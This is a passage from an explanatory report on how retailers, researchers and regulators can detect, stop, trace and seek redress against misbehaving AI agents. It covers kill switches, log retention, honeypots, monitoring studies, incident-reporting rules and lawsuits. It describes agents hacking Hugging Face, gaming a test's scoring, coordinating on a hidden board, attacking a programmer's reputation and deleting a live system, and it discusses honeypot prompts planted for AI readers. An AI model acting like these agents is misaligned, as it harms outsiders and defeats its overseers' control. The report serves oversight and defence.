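3. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the ID to Control Room, and the engines refuse the job's later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers' own code changes often and varies between teams. Faulty code in a job therefore can't by itself prevent the stop.

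According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The delay comes from a cache, which lets the engines run without checking every request with Control Room, and OpenAI hopes to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. In November this rule already covered research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't stop them.

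The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. A faster stop might not have helped Hugging Face much, because after an early warning OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the test, and they didn't learn where the break-in came from until it was over.

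Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI has other systems for taking down public models, so the 35-second limit doesn't show how quickly the company would stop a customer's agent if a retailer complained.

OpenAI can also change a model before letting it run again. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways earlier tests had missed. The company wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access. An outsider can keep such a model off its own site but can't change how the model behaves.

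Operators can buy stop buttons too. In early November the security company CrowdStrike launched an AI Kill Switch for businesses, announcing that an administrator could terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. The version on sale at launch was more limited. It works through a gateway, a server that carries a business's traffic to AI models, and CrowdStrike's *AI Detection and Response* describes it as cutting off chosen models and model providers. A business that used it to stop one bad agent could therefore also stop every useful agent that relied on the same model. Stopping agents by type, or on the computers where they run, was "coming soon". EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that controls for cloud systems, identities, apps and browsers were also unfinished.

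The version on sale can't stop an agent that doesn't use the gateway. Some competing products are more selective, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. Straiker's product, for example, can suspend a single agent or remove its access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI's can act automatically when an agent's security score falls too low, which saves time but could stop a harmless agent if the score is wrong.

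In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga compares a kill switch to a brake and says that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The criticism is fair, though Mitiga is a security company with its own interest in the subject. The boot retailer has the opposite problem, because it can see that the agent is causing trouble but has no access to the kill switch.

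### What can continue after the agent stops

Suppose the operator reads the retailer's complaint and ends the agent's process at three o'clock. Several things may continue.

- **Valid tokens.** Anyone who has a copy can still log in to the accounts.
- **Scheduled jobs.** The operator's computer may restart the agent at four. The agent may also have written an ordinary script that places orders every hour without using a model.
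- **Copies.** The same agent may be running on a second machine, or may have started other agents.
- **Changes to other systems.** TechRadar's list includes newly authorised apps, edits to code repositories, notes for other agents, and webhooks, which are automatic messages that one service sends another when something happens.
- **Published material.** A false review or a malicious package remains available until someone removes it.

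The script is a particular problem for stops that cut off the model. CIOL notes that a research process may keep running after Control Room has stopped its model output, and a script that no longer needs a model could keep doing harm.

The retailer should therefore look for everything the agent has created since its first visit, not just since somebody noticed it. If the vendor later says it has fixed the agent, the Mitiga executive advises replaying the incident to check that the retailer's own alarms would now catch it, and reviewing each permission before letting the agent back in.

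### Keeping evidence before it expires

If harm is continuing, the retailer should block the agent first, because blocking does not delete past records. But it should copy a damaged machine before rebuilding it, because rebuilding can destroy evidence. The retailer needs to save the following:

- Request logs, with network addresses, headers, signatures and exact times, including the time zone
- Records of when it issued and cancelled each token, what the token allowed and who used it
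- Orders, payments and messages, along with the pages the agent received and any unique reference numbers on them
- Copies of posts and packages, made before anyone removes them
- A diary of its own actions, so that investigators can tell a request it blocked from one the agent abandoned

It should store these where the agent can't change them. It can also record a cryptographic digest of each file, a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the file. Records from a shop's own systems are better evidence than the agent's transcript, parts of which may be false, as some were in the Hugging Face case.

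On the day it discovers the incident, the retailer should ask any vendor or host that may be involved to preserve its records too, because some delete them within days.

Many companies delete their own logs after 90 days. OpenAI's email notified Services Australia of an incident 84 days after it happened, counting from the US date. The agency's staff began checking the fault four days later, so under a 90-day rule they would have had two days left to copy the logs.

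| Outsider | Wait for notice | Left of a 90-day log | Left of a 180-day log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 81 days | 171 days |
| Philadelphia police | 81 days | 9 days | 99 days |
| Services Australia | 84 days | 6 days | 96 days |
| Companies breached by Gemini | About 120 days | Nothing; the log expired about 30 days earlier | About 60 days |

An agent may have visited a system before it first does harm there. OpenAI's agents had used leaked credentials on Hugging Face about six weeks before the July attack. An organisation needs logs that go back 176 days to allow for a wait of 120 days, another 42 days of earlier activity and 14 days to respond, so six months is a sensible minimum.

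Privacy is a better reason to hesitate over keeping logs than storage is, because the logs show what each customer looked at. The retailer can limit who may read them, leave out details it doesn't need, and delete them after six months. It should keep the records of an incident separately until any claim or investigation is over. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. A retailer with 1,000,000 sessions a month, 50 requests per session and 500 bytes per log entry would produce 25 gigabytes a month, or 150 gigabytes in six months.

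### What a rollback can undo

Good records also help the retailer repair the damage. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks for this purpose. In their example, a company uses agents for much of its work, and a rollback lets its managers reverse a mistaken change to employees' pay or to internal data. They treat when to undo a decision as a separate question.

How well a rollback works depends mainly on whether the effects have left the system where the action took place.

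| Action | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Placing an order that hasn't shipped | Yes, by cancelling it |
| Changing a price or a delivery address | Yes, if the shop kept the old value and nobody has acted on the new one |
| Making a payment | Sometimes, if the recipient or a bank returns the money |
| Deleting a file | Yes, if there is a backup |
| Publishing an article or a package | Only partly; the site can remove it but can't recall copies |
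| Sending a message | Usually not after someone has read it, though a correction may help |
| Copying private data | No; the owner can change a stolen password but not a medical history |

Even when a rollback is possible, it can harm other people. Suppose the agent alters 300 orders between two and three in the morning, and customers place 40 new orders in that hour. If the retailer restores its two o'clock backup, it loses those 40 orders. To undo only the agent's changes, it needs a record of which account made each change and what the order said before. It also has to check whether anyone has relied on the changes, for instance by shipping an altered order.

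A shop that holds unusually large orders for a day can cancel them without having to recover any goods. But customers could abuse a generous policy on reversing purchases. A shopper who changed her mind might blame her agent, and a fraudster might try to reverse a payment after receiving the goods. The shop could let anyone cancel before shipping, and ask for evidence of a mistake after that.

### When no vendor can suspend the agent

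If the agent is self-hosted, the retailer has no vendor to ask for a suspension, but its own controls still work. Hugging Face contained its intruders without OpenAI's help, and could probably have done the same if they had been self-hosted. It would have had more trouble finding out who sent them and preventing another attempt.

A self-hosted agent also depends on services that other people run, and each of them can cut it off. It needs a shop account and a means of payment to buy boots, and somewhere to publish an attack on a programmer's reputation. The operator can open new accounts, so cutting the agent off works best where accounts are hard to replace. A new bank account takes much longer to get than a new disposable email address, which takes a minute.

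The next step depends on where the machine is. If the operator rents it, the hosting company can shut it down. If it is in an office, the employer can disconnect it after finding it. CrowdStrike (2026) notes that tools that only monitor network traffic can't detect an agent's calls to a model on the same computer. The gateway version of CrowdStrike's own kill switch presumably has the same weakness, so the employer would need software on the computer itself.

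If the machine is in the operator's home, her internet provider could disconnect it. But that might also cut off her family, and she could reconnect through her phone. Otherwise the retailer needs a court order against her, or the police have to seize the machine, and both usually require knowing who or where she is.

A careless operator may stop the agent herself if someone tells her about the problem. If the agent reads replies, as the one that attacked Shambaugh did, the retailer can describe the harm to it and ask it to stop and alert its operator. The agent may ignore the message, so the retailer should keep its block in place while it waits for an answer.

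## Monitoring by researchers, institutes and the public

An online retailer sees only the agents that visit its own shop. Researchers, journalists and public bodies have broader questions, such as how many agents are in use, what harm they do and whether the harm is growing. AI companies hold most of the records that would answer these questions, so everyone else has to use public information or set up something for agents to find.

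### Public code and internet scans

Public code is one of the easier places to count agents because coding agents often list themselves as co-authors of changes they help write. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for such traces and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted a coding agent. A companion paper, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), gives 15% to 19% as of mid-October 2025 and warns that simple searches can produce false positives and count one project several times. Searches also miss agents that leave no signature. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, even though a significant amount of their activity remains undetected.

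Researchers can also scan the internet for computers running a known agent program, but the results depend on what they count. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that early scans for OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, found over 900 installations that anyone could enter without a password. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports from late March of more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of them directly open to attack. Neither figure is a count of OpenClaw agents, because a scan finds only computers that their owners have exposed, often by mistake, and misses a properly configured agent on a home computer.

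Growth figures need similar care because they don't show the starting level. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reports that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, to about 80 times its earlier level. That could mean a rise from one request in a million to 80 in a million, or from one in a thousand to 80 in a thousand.

Some researchers instead look at how websites react to agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 instructions to AI systems embedded in pages. That is only about one instruction for every 78,000 addresses, though the paper calls the practice widespread. Earlier reports suggest that some sites use such instructions to detect or confuse agents.

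### Posts about agents that misbehaved

None of these counts shows how often agents cause trouble. To study this, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, used screenshots people had posted of agents behaving badly. In *Scheming in the wild*, they looked for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. They searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four stages.

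1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each post and its images and gave it a score out of nine. A score of five meant clear evidence of misbehaviour for which an ordinary error was a less plausible explanation. This left 895 posts.
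4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

They tested the scoring on 52 posts that two people had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two people's agreement was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their combined score was 0.77. This is a good result, but a test this small can't rule out a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters when most posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a five to one irrelevant post in 500, those errors would account for more than 360 of the 895.

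Most of the incidents were fairly weak cases, with 516 of the 698 scoring exactly five. Only the agent's article about Shambaugh scored eight, and none scored nine. The method is also better at finding harm to users than harm to outsiders, because users have transcripts they can post, while a retailer whose orders an agent keeps cancelling does not.

### What "Signals in the Noise" proposes

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask whether open-source intelligence, the systematic analysis of publicly available information, could detect AI systems acting outside human control. They exclude deliberate misuse by people and consider two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes its original environment and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an institution legitimately installed goes beyond what the institution intended. They consider the second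 more urgent because it needs no new capabilities. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that deleted and rebuilt a live system in December 2025 to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage.

Their proposal has three layers: the infrastructure an agent needs, its behavior, and the methods investigators already use against human adversaries. From these they derive 12 traces to watch for, and rate how feasible and useful each would be. The table shows seven of the 12.

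| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post of an agent disobeying or manipulating people | High | High |
| Work that goes far beyond the task, or great sophistication spent on a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of an agent on other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
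| Activity in public code, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

Budget records could show that an institution is coming to depend on an agent. If a hospital bought more computing power while cutting the staff who checked its agent's work, its accounts might show both changes, though not whether the agent had done anything wrong.

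Only the first trace has been tested on a large scale, in the study of posts on X. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who led that study, also advised Bollinger and colleagues, so their support for the method is not independent. Most of the other ratings rest on published literature and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and human-rights investigation. Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory and say nobody has validated them against real incidents of lost control, because no such incidents have been confirmed.

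An advanced agent usually sends each step of its reasoning to one of a few cloud companies, and Bollinger and colleagues call this traffic the most reliable place to detect it. But outsiders can't see the traffic, and Bollinger and colleagues say that tapping it would require different legal authority and oversight. This method would also miss self-hosted agents. For now, members of the public can do more with posts, code and official records.

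### Decoys that attract agents

Researchers can also attract agents with a honeypot, a decoy such as a server that looks easy to break into but has no real use. Honest people have little reason to log in, so most visitors are attackers. The difficulty is that nearly all of these attackers are ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran decoy servers at ten network addresses for about three months, giving some of them names that suggested a government defence site. They used two tests to identify AI agents.

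- **Telling agents from scripts.** The server's messages included instructions that only a reader could follow. One mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A simple script would ignore this, but a language model might enter "Washington". The server then asked for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, in the hope of learning what its operator had told it to do.
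- **Telling agents from people.** A person could also answer the question, but would need several seconds to read it and type. The researchers' own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

The servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which eight, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. In one suspicious session, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

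By December 2025, the dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions. It listed 14 "potential" agents, which had followed the hidden instructions, and three "confirmed" ones, which had also replied quickly. The 14 entries are attempts from only seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

These low numbers are some evidence that few agents were attacking servers at random, but the test may have missed most of them. It detects only agents that obey instructions planted by a stranger, and AI companies increasingly train their models to resist such instructions. It also misses agents that respond too slowly to pass the timing test. An attacker with a particular target, such as Hugging Face in July 2026, may never visit a decoy.

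Many attackers don't interact with a server long enough for researchers to observe an exchange. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) reports 177,622 logins to 11 decoy servers over 15 days. In 99.23% of these sessions, the visitor never opened an interactive command line. That left about 1,400 sessions in which researchers could observe a person or program responding to the server line by line.

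*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of decoy that requires the agent to provide written information before it can get what it is seeking. The method doesn't depend on the agent obeying hidden instructions. To obtain a set of access keys, for example, the agent may have to describe a change it is supposedly making. Different models write these descriptions differently, so a classifier can compare the text with samples from known models. The decoy may also request the model's name, and it can delay its response to measure how long the agent's software waits before timing out.

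In tests with 15 models, this method identified the right model 90% to 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped identify the model. The researchers ran these agents themselves, so the results don't show how many agents are attacking real systems. The writing test picks the closest match among the models it covers, so it will misidentify any other model. Still, an authority tracing an agent could use the likely model to decide which vendor to ask first.

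Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat from hacking agents. They recommend that organisations already running decoys start collecting data on agents, which should be cheaper than building new decoy networks.

### Why incident databases can't give a rate

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take many of their cases from news reports, so somebody usually has to notice an event, recognise that AI was involved and get a journalist interested before it appears there. The false murder tip in Philadelphia went into a spam filter, and nobody outside would have heard of it if Anthropic hadn't searched its own records.

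As Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out, news coverage favours events that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, so the databases probably miss many technical failures. An entry can also take days, weeks or months to appear.

The number of entries therefore depends on how much people use agents, how many incidents come to light, and how safe the agents are. Suppose a database has 20 entries one year and 100 the next. The table shows two hypothetical explanations for the increase.

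| | First year | Second year, if agents became safer | Second year, if agents became more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carried out | 10 million | 100 million | 20 million |
| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that reached the database | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 20 | 250 |

The database looks the same whether the risk per task fell by four-fifths or rose two and a half times.

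The study of posts on X has a similar problem, because the researchers didn't know how many tasks agents had carried out. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. This makes it less likely that people were just talking more about scheming. But some of the rise may reflect wider use of agents, which were spreading quickly at the time. OpenClaw alone reached hundreds of thousands of installations within weeks in late 2025.

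To estimate how often agents cause harm, someone would have to count their tasks and check a random sample. A model vendor could do this for the agents it hosts, although it might not see the effects on outsiders. Nobody could do it for all self-hosted agents. Incident databases are still useful because they show that a type of harm is possible and give other organisations an example to test their defences against.

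### Gaps that NIST found

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines why even the companies that run AI systems find it hard to monitor them. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from at least ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six questions: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, whether people can understand it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects people on a large scale.

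The problems they list include detecting deception and "drift", a gradual change in how a system performs. Records may be spread across several machines and companies. Organisations also struggle to hire people with the right skills, and share too little information about data, the parts of their models, and incidents. Workshop participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents. It is also unsettled who should monitor, how often, how much to automate, and how to avoid burdening users.

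The lack of shared information is probably the biggest obstacle for outsiders. Services Australia could have had excellent staff and methods and still not known that OpenAI held a record of an agent entering its portal. The NIST report is less useful for measuring agents across society, because it deliberately leaves out topics such as how widely people have adopted AI. It also collects experts' views without measuring how common each problem is.

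### What access to a company's records adds

The inquiry by researchers from METR and Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack shows how much more investigators can learn from inside a company. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. Investigators could not have learned this from Hugging Face's logs alone, nor could they have learned that hundreds of agents had been coordinating on a hidden message board.

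At least one agent refused to take part in the attack and called another agent's actions malicious, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. An investigator who had only the victim's records would not have known about that agent, because it left the victim alone. Such refusals matter for understanding why some agents join an attack and others don't.

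OpenAI requested METR's analysis and limited it to 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period covers the agents' earlier activity on Hugging Face in May. METR took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. That removes one reason to go easy on OpenAI, though a group that wants to be given access again may still have others.

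Even with limited access, outside investigators reported evidence that OpenAI left out of its own report. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* notes that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, whereas the outside report does quote it. A reader in the LessWrong discussion praised the investigators but objected to the restrictions. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash, with the freedom to publish the findings.

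### When monitoring agents means monitoring people

An agent's transcript may also reveal what its user was buying, writing or worrying about. Public monitoring could therefore become a way to watch users, even if researchers care only about the software. The study of X collected about 4,900 posts for every incident it found.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and user IDs before showing posts to reviewers, and used only language models that don't keep inputs for training. They argue that people had shared these posts publicly to warn others. That is a fair defence for using a screenshot someone posts of an agent deleting her files, but it is weaker for the millions of other posts that matched the keywords, and for anyone else whose name appears in a screenshot. Removing a username may not hide the author if a search for the exact words still finds the post. Researchers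 could reduce the risk by promptly deleting posts that fail the first screening and paraphrasing any they publish.

Monitoring traffic to cloud companies would be much more intrusive, because it could show who uses AI and when, including people whose agents had done nothing wrong. It should start with totals that don't identify customers, and nobody should look at an individual account without a specific reason.

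Decoys usually collect less about innocent people. Fayolle and colleagues, for example, put their test websites at a randomly generated address so that people wouldn't find them by accident. But Palisade's dashboard publishes the full network addresses of suspected agents, and an address may belong to someone whose computer an attacker has taken over.

Some researchers have designed decoys that break into the attacker's machine to learn more. Pasquini and colleagues avoid this because it can amount to hacking back. It could also hurt the wrong person. In the Hugging Face attack, such a decoy could have broken into the Modal customer's application that the agents had taken over.

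## What publishers owe outsiders, and who should hold the power to act

The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack saw OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited them in. Services Australia learned about the agent in its portal because OpenAI wrote to it nearly three months later. Outsiders would be in a stronger position if they had a right to be told about such an incident, to have the agent traced, or to have it stopped. The table shows how far four instruments provide these rights.

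| Instrument | Force and date | Right to be told | Right to have the agent traced | Right to have it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary US guidance, 16 October 2026 | None, but companies should notify those whose systems their agents compromised | None, but companies should share timelines and transcripts with them | None, but companies should shut down the agents involved |
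| EU AI Act | Binding law since August 2024, with duties starting in stages; those for high-risk systems do not apply yet | People who deal directly with an AI system should learn that it is one; incident reports go to authorities | None | An outsider can complain to an authority, which may act |
| California's SB 53 | Binding state law since 1 January 2026 | None; incident reports go to the state | None | None |
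| Negligence and agency law | Binding law that courts have built up over many decades | Possible, if a court recognises a duty to warn | Through a court order during a lawsuit | Through an injunction |

### Ten practices in five stages

The October practices come from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their title uses "super intelligence" (SI) because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order told US agencies to use that term for AI. An "SI agent" in the document is therefore an AI agent.

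The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA specifically mentions unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit that description. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review gives the fullest account of the five stages.

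1. **Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** The organisation gives an agent access only to what its task requires and sends any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. It assumes that the agent will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts.
2. **Detect (practices 3 and 4).** It defines what each agent may do, then monitors the model, the harness, the computer and the network. It keeps the logs where agents can't change them and tests whether an agent could fool the monitors. It also plants canaries, here meaning signals that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area.
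3. **Respond (practices 5 and 6).** It shuts down the affected runs automatically, pauses similar agents and revokes the credentials they obtained. It saves the model, the logs and even the actions that its controls rejected. People verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family under investigation.
4. **Recover (practice 7).** It rebuilds from clean copies and confirms that the new controls would have caught the incident. If the incident happened during training, it also avoids a repair that would teach the model to hide its behaviour better.
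5. **Report (practices 8 to 10).** It notifies affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public.

OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service on 5 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days later. Under practice 7, OpenAI would have had to verify that its containment worked before resuming them.

### What counts as a control incident

The practices are built around a new term, the "SI control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. The policies can be implicit, so the operator need not have written down every forbidden action. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

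In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. One event can be both. An unauthorised payment, a message to a stranger or the misuse of a physical machine can be a control incident even if no hacking is involved.

The agencies don't count an action as a control incident if an attacker instructed it, so they may classify two orders differently even when they look identical to the boot retailer. If an agent orders 500 pairs because it decided by itself that the boots will sell out, that could be a control incident. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into placing the same order, the agencies would treat the order as instructed and exclude it.

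The distinction helps the publisher, which would fix the two faults differently, and cybersecurity guidance already covers attacks. It is much less useful for deciding whether to warn the retailer, who has 500 pairs to deal with either way. The publisher may also need weeks to work out whether an attacker was involved, and it should warn the retailer before then.

Under Practice 8, organisations should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they weren't the final target. Those parties would include the Modal customer whose application the agents used to launch much of the Hugging Face attack. Organisations should also give the affected parties' investigators timelines and transcripts. National Law Review's account includes no deadline for the notice.

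Practice 8 may not cover some victims. The agent in Philadelphia sent a false murder tip through a public form that worked as intended, and nobody broke into a system belonging to Scott Shambaugh either. But the document lists an unauthorised message to an outsider as an example of a control incident, so it would make sense to notify the people who receive such messages too.

### The complaint that victims are left out

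In the TechRadar opinion article, the Mitiga executive objects that the practices address the wrong people, or at least too few people. None of the outsiders in the incidents he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also points out that the monitoring practice covers the model, harness, computer and network but omits the systems that issue and check credentials. A released agent acts mostly through those credentials, and they leave records that the agent didn't write.

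The criticism is a little harsh, since practice 8 exists to benefit victims. But a victim can't use it if the company stays silent.

He advises potential victims to make themselves easy to find and to put notification terms in their contracts with agent vendors. Those terms help a company that buys an agent, but the boot retailer has no contract with the publisher of a stranger's agent, so it can only publish a security contact and check the inbox. Services Australia had such an inbox, but its staff took more than a day to notice OpenAI's email.

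The reply to the criticism is that more guidance is coming. In early November NIST published Internal Report 8621, about a May workshop with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. A possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm, whether or not anyone attacked a computer.

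Part B could help someone like Shambaugh, but NIST has not committed to writing it and has set no deadlines for any of this work. ExecutiveGov also reports that future phases of the October guidance may address the training and evaluation of agents, which would again be advice for developers. In May, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance for organisations that adopt agents, so it is not addressed to the boot retailer, which hasn't adopted the agent that is cancelling its orders.

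ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that vendors, cloud providers and resellers may control the records a victim needs. Participants in the workshop wanted contracts to include incident notices, audit rights and commitments to keep evidence. They also recognised that saved prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information.

A case this year shows why even organisations with working defences need to be notified of breaches. According to SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, two of the organisations that Claude breached and Anthropic was able to reach had detected nothing until they were told. The commentary also describes how Irregular, a company that runs tests for AI developers, traced its customers' public disclosures to a fault in a single test scenario, fixed the fault and notified the affected parties.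 The commentator wants customers to have a contractual right to ask, months later, whether such a fault affected their tests.

### Laws that send the report to somebody else

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent's brief visit to a statistics portal may not meet this definition. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to many of the incidents in 2026.

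Two other provisions of the Act give outsiders more. Companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people have to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Someone who receives a message from an agent could benefit from this, though the notice needn't say whose agent it is. The rule doesn't require notice when an agent sends an order to a shop's server, because the server isn't a person. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can also complain to a national authority. The complaint may lead to an investigation, but doesn't entitle the complainant to have a particular agent stopped.

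In California, SB 53 requires frontier developers, which train models using very large amounts of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most categories in the definition require injury, death or a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might meet that test, but the visit to Services Australia probably would not.

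Members of the public can report incidents to the same California office. But the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so a victim who reports an incident can't find out what the developer told the state.

Ordinary data-breach laws have a different gap. They generally require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected. If an agent copied the boot retailer's customer list, the retailer might have to write to every customer, but these laws would not usually require the agent's publisher to tell the retailer.

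Official thinking about incident reporting also favours governments. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the May workshop, defines incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would make the Pentagon's big AI suppliers report security incidents within 72 hours. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's own disclosure policy of 16 September favours openness "even when significance is uncertain". That policy is more generous to outsiders, but OpenAI can change it whenever it likes.

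### What an outsider could win in court

To win a negligence case, the retailer would have to show that somebody owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues from cases in several countries that a defendant needs to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. This weakens the defence that agents are unpredictable. Enough agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that an operator who leaves one running over a weekend with no spending limit would struggle to claim that the resulting loss was unforeseeable.

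The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is financial, which could include cancelled orders and wasted staff time. The retailer may do better with a contract claim against the customer whose account the agent used.

Agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, doesn't treat an AI agent as a legal agent, because software isn't a person. But that doesn't free the company behind it from responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice. Moffatt was the airline's customer, so an outsider might have a harder case. *Mobley v. Workday* is closer to an outsider's situation, because a job applicant sued the company that supplied employers with screening software. In July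 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue a claim that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, an outsider could sometimes sue a vendor as well as the operator.

Some lawyers would go further and make operators strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question and warn that operators may stop using agents if they cannot practically manage or insure the risk. Florida has already included a strict liability claim in a suit against OpenAI, though over harm from its chatbot, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

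It is less clear whether a publisher has to warn a victim it discovers in its logs. US courts sometimes require people to warn others of a danger they have created, but mostly when the danger is physical. A Canadian case may help clarify a related duty, as British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a school shooting (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

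### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the community. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring and misled the public about its safeguards.

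OpenAI says California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

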